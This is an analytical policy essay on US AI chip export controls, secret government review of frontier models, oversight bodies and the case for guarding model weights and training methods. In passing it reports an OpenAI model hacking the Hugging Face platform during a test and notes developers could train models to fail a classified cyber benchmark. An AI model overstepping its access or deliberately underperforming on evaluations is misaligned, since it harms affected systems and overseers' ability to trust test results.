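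Larger cases are unproven. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro Computer servers to China. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company whose subsidiary reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. US agents and Singapore's police have inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The US investigation was still open in mid-November 2026, at least 22 months after it began. Singapore and Malaysia are also looking into whether companies sent chips on to other countries in breach of their declarations.

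*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to run and enforce controls on goods ranging from machine tools to handcuffs. That figure is two years old, but even a much larger budget would be small compared with this one suspect's reported purchases. This helps explain why the November rule relies so heavily on exporters to do the checking. Exporters have the staff and the customer records, but they also earn money from each sale, and BIS still has to find out when one of them hasn't checked carefully.

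Some members of Congress support the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to have built-in security features. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes it because such mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association's members would have to pay for the features, but the technical objection could still be right. A chip that reported its location could reveal that it had left Malaysia, but not that a company in Hangzhou was renting it over the network, which is the problem the November rule is meant to solve.

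### Whether the controls preserve a lead

Defenders of the controls argue that the best models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, that China can't make enough of them, and that the controls keep it from buying or renting the rest. In their view, this keeps the United States and its allies ahead for long enough to matter, particularly in military uses.

There is good evidence that China is short of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, together they would have equalled about 13% of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's output may have grown since. But if Alibaba did rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, that also suggests the company couldn't get enough good chips in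 China.

It is much less certain that the controls keep the remaining chips out of reach. Prosecutions give only a minimum for smuggling, because they leave out everyone who wasn't caught. Until November 2026, renting chips was legal in many cases, or at least companies thought so, so Chinese companies may have had years of access to computing power that import figures don't include. It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule. The controls still have some effect despite the leaks, because a company that has to smuggle its chips pays more, waits longer and can't easily get repairs. Critics who call the controls porous would have to show that the leaks are large compared with what China would have bought without the controls.

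Another objection is that the controls help China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese customers who can't rely on Nvidia have a strong reason to buy from Huawei and write their software for its chips, and some won't return to Nvidia. However, Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, and China was subsidising its chipmakers well before 2022.

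Whether the chip controls increase Huawei's production depends on what limits it. If Huawei lacks customers, the controls will raise production by sending it more of them. If it lacks the machines to make advanced chips, which the United States and its allies also restrict, more orders will mostly lead to longer waits, at least for some years. Kessler's figure suggests that machines were the tighter limit in 2025, so the controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than the controls on chips.

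The two rules of 2026 make sense together as a way to sell China older chips while denying it the newest, because a data centre in Malaysia could rent Chinese companies the Blackwell processors that nobody may normally sell to China. But if the aim is to limit China's total computing capacity, the rules don't make much sense together, because a single licence for 10,000 H200s would supply 13 times as much computing power as a foreign data centre may rent to a Chinese company without a licence.

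## Government decisions made in secret and who can check them

Officials decide on such a licence in private, and the law keeps almost everyone else from finding out what they decided or why. Officials now review the most capable new AI models in much the same way. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because a licence application can contain trade secrets and a security test can reveal weaknesses. The public then depends on delegated oversight, and the people who check on its behalf need access to the evidence, enough expertise to understand it, independence from those they check, and freedom to report what they find to someone who can act on it.

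### Export licences

A company that wants to export controlled chips applies to BIS, which normally consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go up to the president. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant, who then has 20 days to respond. Nobody gets a similar chance to object to a licence that BIS intends to grant, and a competitor or campaign group would first have to know about the application.

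The public usually cannot check export licensing decisions, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to withhold licence applications and decisions unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

Courts provide little check on BIS. Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge will check whether the agency followed the proper steps and had a rational basis. But Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under the 2018 act from that law. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but those arguments are much harder to win. So WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority for the November 2026 rule may never be tested in an ordinary lawsuit.

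Congress has much better access, at least in law. BIS must give licence information to a committee responsible for export controls if its chair or senior minority member asks. Members can't make confidential information public unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A minority member whose request goes unanswered can do little more than complain, because issuing a subpoena generally takes a majority. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committee chairs in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers' promises to investigate Nvidia and chip sales, among other things.

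The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which Trump signed in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to send some congressional committees a yearly report on export licence applications without being asked. The report must include the buyer, the item and the decision. But the law covers only buyers that are on certain US restricted lists and are in countries under a US arms embargo. It therefore leaves out H200s sold to a Chinese company that is not on those lists, as well as every licence for the Gulf states that have bought the most AI chips.

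### The Gulf chip agreements

Those licences are a hard test of the system, because critics allege a conflict of interest that involves the president himself.

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5,000 MW data-centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The public knows these quantities because the department chose to announce them. The department also said the companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the requirements. It loosened its controls on the Emirates further in July 2026.

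The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Emirati investment firm, had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial for a $2 billion investment. The Trump family owns part of World Liberty and profits from the currency. About two weeks after the investment became public, the White House agreed to let the Emirates have the chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, investors backed by Tahnoon had also agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

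The White House denies any connection and says Trump has no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. But the trust exists for Trump's benefit, so he can still profit from the business. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute doesn't apply to presidents, so it falls to Congress to investigate.

The licence files could narrow the question considerably, because they should show whether officials at Defense, State or Energy objected, whether anyone overruled them, and which security conditions changed. They probably wouldn't prove a motive. But if the security officials had supported the exports from the start, the files would be the White House's best defence, and the Commerce Secretary has the power to publish them.

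Companies have to send their comments on the November 2026 rule on rented chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The council is harder to oversee than BIS. The head of BIS needs Senate confirmation and testifies before committees, while the national security adviser needs no confirmation and the council's staff rarely testify. A federal appeals court also ruled in 1996 that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to the council.

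### How the government reviews new models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had asked AI companies for 90 days of access to their new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks for up to 30. The process works roughly like this:

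1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials test the model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The tests form a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials.
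3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company on the list, for instance, could use the model to find weak points in its own systems before attackers do.

The process is voluntary, and Trump stated in the order that it doesn't authorise any licensing requirement for new models.

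Agencies had 60 days to turn this outline into a detailed framework. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the result, that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. During the review, developers must store the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who uses it. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

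The government sees the test results and can share them with developers "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) suspects that developers' staff who lack a security clearance may not learn how their model scored. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview.

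A developer that objects to a decision can withdraw from the process, but the order gives it no right to challenge the decision in court. Withdrawing may also be riskier than it sounds. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until US officials had tested them, according to Politico reporting relayed by enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The companies had to choose between working with a respected tester and keeping the goodwill of a government that had already tried to blacklist Anthropic. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute did test Astra before its release, so either OpenAI had more room to refuse or it had shared the model before the request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto"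 licensing system. That seems a bit strong on this evidence, which comes from anonymous sources and concerns early access for a foreign tester, not permission to release a model. But companies that depend on government contracts and export licences have good reason not to treat such a request as optional.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework and would not publish it. Axios reported that the White House showed companies the final text at a meeting where they could not photograph or scan the document, so some of them now rely on memory.

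In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The free-market Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for any result. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big companies have seen the rules while most open-source developers haven't. Those developers may not need the rules today, since the framework leaves out open models. But a small company deciding whether to keep its next model closed would want to know what rules it would face if it did.

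On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis of the framework (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out its case). The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

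| Records withheld | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, covering the legal authority for the framework | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

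The national-security claim for the framework is odd because that exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only properly classified information. In August, the benchmark and its thresholds were classified but the framework was not, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson who defended withholding unclassified material by saying that being unclassified didn't mean officials were "going to broadcast them to everyone".

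Officials may have classified some or all of the framework later. Executive Order 13526 permits this even after someone has requested a document, but only if a very senior official directs the decision on each document. A judge could ask when that happened and could read the seven pages in private. Deliberation and legal advice are also weaker grounds for withholding a finished policy than a draft, although the government separately claims a privilege for presidential communications. Protect Democracy could still lose, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

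As of 4 December, there was no public sign that the White House had released the framework or that a court had ruled on the exemptions. Members of Congress who wanted the framework had about as little access to it as the public. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still demanding answers.

The names of the trusted partners may matter more to other businesses than the framework does. A bank that gets a powerful hacking tool a month early can repair its systems while its competitors wait. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, so an AI company's existing customers may have been more likely to be chosen. A hospital that has never bought from one of these companies has no published criteria to meet and no obvious body to appeal to.

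### The secret benchmark

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Suppose it contains 50 ways to break into a computer network, and the government's defensive software detects 35 of them. If the NSA published the tests and the results, attackers would know which 15 to use. Hickok, who is critical of the order overall, accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out what the government can and can't detect. Publication could also allow a developer to avoid the review by training its model to fail the test.

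She objects that outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the test consistently. For example, two companies could submit models in the same week that each succeed at 30 of the 50 attacks, and the NSA director could designate one model as covered but not the other. There might be a sound technical reason, such as which 30 attacks each model managed, or one company's chief executive might get on better with the president. The company that has to wait probably wouldn't know its rival's score, and the public wouldn't know that either model had been tested.

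The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related weakness in having the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside has the job of catching the director's mistakes.

The argument for secrecy is convincing for the test questions and detailed results, but for little else. Attackers wouldn't find it easier to break into anything if they knew how many models the government had reviewed, that every model had taken the same test, or what the criteria were for becoming a trusted partner. The case for publishing the threshold is less clear, though "30 out of 50" reveals little to someone who doesn't know what the 50 are.

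An outsider with a security clearance could check for consistency without publishing the test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing those criteria would reveal very little that is secret. Using the research centres would help against technical mistakes, but less against favouritism. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so those centres would be much less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

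Meanwhile, the public has lost its main source of unclassified federal test results. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hickok writes that the administration asked it to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order. It has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, but it will also make favourable results for companies the White House likes harder to believe.

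### Auditors and whistleblowers

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to put internal controls on its models, set up a team to check them, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

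The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Each company will choose and pay its auditor and decide what the auditor sees. The findings will go to the board committee, and the companies haven't promised to share them with the government or the public.

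Financial auditors are useful even though their clients pay them too, but public companies must have an audit, regulators inspect the auditors, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. Auditors also can't learn from a company what it doesn't know itself. Ten members of Congress noted in a letter that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its model had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. They concluded that the public can't depend on "self-selected public reporting" of such incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

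State law is starting to fill some of these gaps. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A legal requirement means a company can't cancel the audit, and validation should keep out incompetent auditors. But neither measure necessarily permits auditors to report to the authorities.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of certain kinds to it within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill is friendlier to developers in other respects. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The bill would also override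 some state laws on audits and incident reports, so it could replace Illinois's requirements on these with ones written by a company they would regulate.

Employees often know more than any auditor. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of them if they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate, and the company can't use an NDA to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

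SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an accountant who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't cover telling the press. Jacob Coxon took a kind of risk that SB 53 doesn't address when he resigned from Anthropic in September and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. No state law can authorise an engineer to reveal a classified benchmark score, so an engineer who believed that the NSA had wrongly cleared a model would need to use the federal channels for classified complaints.

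### How classified programmes are checked

The United States has overseen secret programmes for decades. The intelligence agencies must keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of their work. Inspectors general investigate from inside the agencies and report to the agency head and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has staff with security clearances and can write a classified report alongside a public one.

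| Who checks | Access | Expertise | Independence | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Agencies must inform them, but decide how much detail to volunteer | Small staffs, few with a background in AI | Elected, and control the agencies' budgets | Mostly to other cleared members |
| Inspector general | Nearly all of the agency's records | Professional investigators | The president can dismiss them | To the agency head and Congress |
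| GAO | Broad by law, though intelligence agencies have often resisted | Many auditors and some technologists | Works for Congress | Publishes most of its work, except for classified details |
| Auditor under the accord | Whatever the company allows | Depends on the firm | The company chooses and pays | To the company's board |
| Employee under SB 53 | What the job provides | Usually very good | Works for the company, with protection from retaliation | To authorities and managers |

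The committees are far more independent than a company's auditor, but secrecy limits what they can do with what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". The committee had access to classified briefings, so Wyden knew that the answer was false and that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he couldn't say so publicly. The public found out in June, when Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

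Inspectors general are vulnerable in a different way, because the president can dismiss them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An inspector general who investigates favouritism by the White House now has to consider the risk of being dismissed in the same way.

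Oversight of AI is also divided among committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, while other committees deal with export licences and with the Commerce Department's testing centre. A single committee on AI could see how these decisions fit together, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

Existing watchdogs could close some of the gap in the review of new models without a new committee or law. Hickok is right that Trump gave the GAO no role in the order, but Trump can't take away the role the GAO already has, and Congress can ask it to audit the process. The NSA's inspector general could also compare every model's scores with the director's decisions. Either office could then publish a short unclassified answer on whether models with similar results got similar treatment, without describing any tests.

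## The argument that strategic AI work must be kept secret

Secrecy about the government's hacking test protects a list of questions and answers. Some people want much broader secrecy, covering the most capable models, the methods behind them and sometimes the buildings that house them, because they expect a rival state to take whatever it can. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival that got hold of a model's weights, or the methods used to train it, would gain a great deal.
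2. Openness makes this much more likely.
3. Secrecy can last long enough to matter.
4. Secrecy costs less than the loss it prevents.

All four have to hold for the same piece of information.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, by about 2027, and that its successors would decide military competition between the United States and China. He complained that AI companies guarded their work about as well as "random tech startups", and wanted them to protect their model weights and the technical breakthroughs behind new models, which he called algorithmic secrets. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher also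 argue that the security of these companies is a national security responsibility that Washington shouldn't leave to them as a business decision.

### What a rival would gain

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND. Someone who stole the weights would pay none of that. The thief would still need computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and would need to know its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China could rapidly adapt a stolen model to its own ends.

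How much this matters depends on the model. Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't have done much for China. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research, because the thief could use it to build something better. But running thousands of copies of such a model takes a lot of chips, which export controls make harder to get. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* places the main risk in unreleased models that companies use internally. That seems right, because a rival can often pay to use a released model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

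A stolen method is more valuable than a stolen model in one respect, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply a method can benefit from it only by selling it to someone who has them.

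Aschenbrenner thinks American companies' secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, which looks too high. He assumes that better methods alone roughly triple the value of compute each year, so a tenfold advantage would require a two-year lead in methods and a hundredfold advantage a four-year lead. According to *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China is only seven or eight months behind the US frontier. At his rate, a lead of that length is worth about twice the compute. The lead in methods alone is probably shorter, because Chinese companies are also short of chips. Doubling the value of compute would still be a large advantage, and a single breakthrough that nobody else was close to finding could be worth far more.

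### Openness, theft and RAND's five levels

The second premise is true almost by definition for model weights, because publishing them gives them to every rival at once. For other information, whether it holds depends on what the developer discloses. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer can be open about some of these and closed about others.

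Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use the technology. He worried about the final stage before superintelligent AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argued, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them will be close to the lead, and the leader can't slow down without being overtaken. He therefore had doubts about openness on code, science and possibly capabilities. But he favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

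His distinction is useful, but safety work can be hard to separate from methods. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This technique also made language models much more useful, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a method that would have helped a rival with every later generation of models. A company that shares all its safety research will therefore sometimes share a commercial advantage too.

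A more serious objection to the second premise is that spies can steal information that companies don't publish. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes, without claiming proof, that China is already "getting nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If he were right, secrecy would keep the information from residents, legislators and independent researchers, but not from China. Withholding information from the public is therefore of little use unless the company can also prevent theft.

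RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have used against real targets. It also defined five security levels (SLs), each of which includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or trying many targets |
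| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. The leading states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their best people and tools for a few targets. The weights of a model that could change the military balance would probably be one of those targets.

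Because the weights are a very big file, SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If that hardware let out one megabyte a second, the model could still send its users more than 150,000 words every second, but a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy one terabyte of weights, and someone might notice in that time.

Methods cannot be protected in this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five similar levels for them and point out that a person can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. The experts they consulted rated human weaknesses, such as careless talk, as highly exploitable by every kind of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person know only what their job requires. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens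 needed the details of any one breakthrough.

Companies say little about where they stand on RAND's scale. In 2024 Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own similar scale of 0 to 4. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted protections against most criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It didn't claim to be able to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically. These protections cover much of SL3, but not all of it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay, describes the companies as far from able to keep out a determined state. There is no public sign that any of them has since reached SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first revision of a detailed standard for that level.

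Even SL5 wouldn't guarantee protection against theft. RAND notes that the US intelligence agencies have themselves suffered severe breaches, and Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project despite its guards and censors. A realistic aim is to make theft slower, rarer and more expensive.

### Days, months and years

The third premise is about how long a secret gives its owner an advantage. The advantage can end long before the secrecy does. A company could keep the weights of a 2023 model secret for 20 years, but within two or three years few people would want to steal them.

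Some secrets last only days. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Selling a product based on a new approach also reveals that the approach works. When OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, it didn't publish the method, but competitors learned that it was worth training a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

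That method stayed exclusive for about four months after o1 appeared. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with broadly similar performance, and published its weights and an account of its training that others could use to build similar models. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own.

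Other secrets last for years. Aschenbrenner's best example is quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which he says keep their edge even though an employee could explain some of their strategies to a competitor in an hour. The comparison suggests that AI companies could keep secrets too, but they have two disadvantages. First, they sell the public access to their models, which customers can then study, while trading firms don't sell access to their strategies. Second, trading firms often use agreements that bar departing employees from joining a competitor for a year or more, but California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, generally won't enforce such agreements. An engineer there can move straight to a competitor, and although she mustn't take files or disclose trade secrets, she will still remember which experiments failed. Even Jane Street sued a competitor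 in 2024, claiming that two former traders had taken a very profitable strategy with them.

The best general evidence on how long an advantage lasts is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. The two estimates use different measures, so they don't show that the gap shrank by nine months. Together with the figure of seven or eight months for China, they suggest that competitors usually match a new capability within a year.

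These figures could understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to do well on known tests. The figures also measure the lag between public releases, and a closed company may have used its model internally for months before releasing it. A rival three months behind the best public model may therefore be six months behind the best model in use.

We also can't infer from the lag how competitors catch up. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that, without better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Two years later China was still months rather than years behind, which is consistent with leaks, but also with Chinese researchers making the same discoveries themselves or learning from American models' answers. Better security would lengthen the lead only to the extent that theft and leaks had been shortening it.

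A lead of a few months can still be useful. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six months of extra work to make a finished system safe. With a lead of eight months, it could do the work and stay ahead, but with a lead of three, it would have to choose between the two. Defenders against hackers can benefit from even shorter leads, which is why trusted partners are given early access to new models. So the third premise is true for some purposes, but it supports months of secrecy, not the multi-year leads that Aschenbrenner expected.

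### Whether the price is worth paying

Some people object that security slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that it is better for the United States to progress at 90% of full speed and keep the benefit than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. This is a good argument if the alternative is to lose everything. But the lag suggests that rivals catch up partly by their own efforts, which security can't stop.

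A company whose new security measures slow its work by 10% loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. The measures increase its lead over a rival if they prevent leaks that would have saved the rival three months a year, but reduce it if the leaks would have saved only two weeks. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can estimate these numbers with much confidence, and the insiders may not be able to either.

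The slowdown also depends on the level of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two security levels for protecting methods are mostly ordinary good practice and add little burden, and that the third can probably be reached without making a company unrecognisable. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. At those levels, productivity could fall by much more than 10%, particularly at companies where many researchers are foreign citizens who might fail or refuse the vetting. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that protecting against states would also slow safety research.

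The first three levels therefore seem clearly justified for valuable methods, while the case for the top two depends on how dangerous the next models will be. Aschenbrenner would start on those two now, before that is known, because he thinks the preparations need years. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the case for better security doesn't depend on that date. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* describes Anthropic's best models as cyberweapons that can already undermine critical infrastructure, and a thief could run such a model without the company's restrictions.

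Companies still have a reason to spend too little on security. One that slows down to protect its models may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls this a market failure. A government could correct it by requiring the same protection from every leading company or by paying for some of it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Aschenbrenner goes further and reports an unnamed expert's view that only something like a government project could reduce China's chance of stealing the weights to below 10%. The figure is one person's guess, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the expert arrived at it.

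Secrecy also harms people outside the companies, who lose the chance to find mistakes or object to decisions. Leicht considers tighter state control of AI inevitable and the security risks real, but he fears that this control will concentrate power in intelligence agencies and political appointees. He wants security measures that also distribute some of that power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China and to show the government and the public more clearly how far AI is automating AI research. These aims are compatible, because a company could, for example, report that its models do a quarter of its research without revealing how it trained them.

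### The argument applied to four kinds of information

| Information | Value to a rival | How long secrecy helps | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed frontier model | Very high, especially before release | Usually months | Strong |
| New training methods | High for a rival with enough chips | Weeks to years | Strong for a few methods, for a limited time |
| A site's security layout | High for a thief or saboteur | As long as the layout is in use | Strong |
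| A site's yearly water and power use | Very low for water, low for power | Hardly at all for power | Weak |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because almost nobody needs a copy to oversee a company. Testers can query the model through a controlled interface, and the few who must examine the weights can do so on the company's premises. The company can keep the weights secret and still disclose that the model exists and how it did on safety tests. The argument for secrecy doesn't apply to weights that a company has already published, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them.

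The case for hiding training methods is strong for a few recent discoveries. It weakens as they age, so a sensible policy would include an expiry date. For example, a company could review each secret after six months and publish those that competitors have clearly matched. An indefinite ban on discussing training would mostly protect methods that rivals already use, and would make it harder for outside researchers to find flaws in them. Where a method makes models safer but adds little to their abilities, Bostrom's argument supports sharing it immediately.

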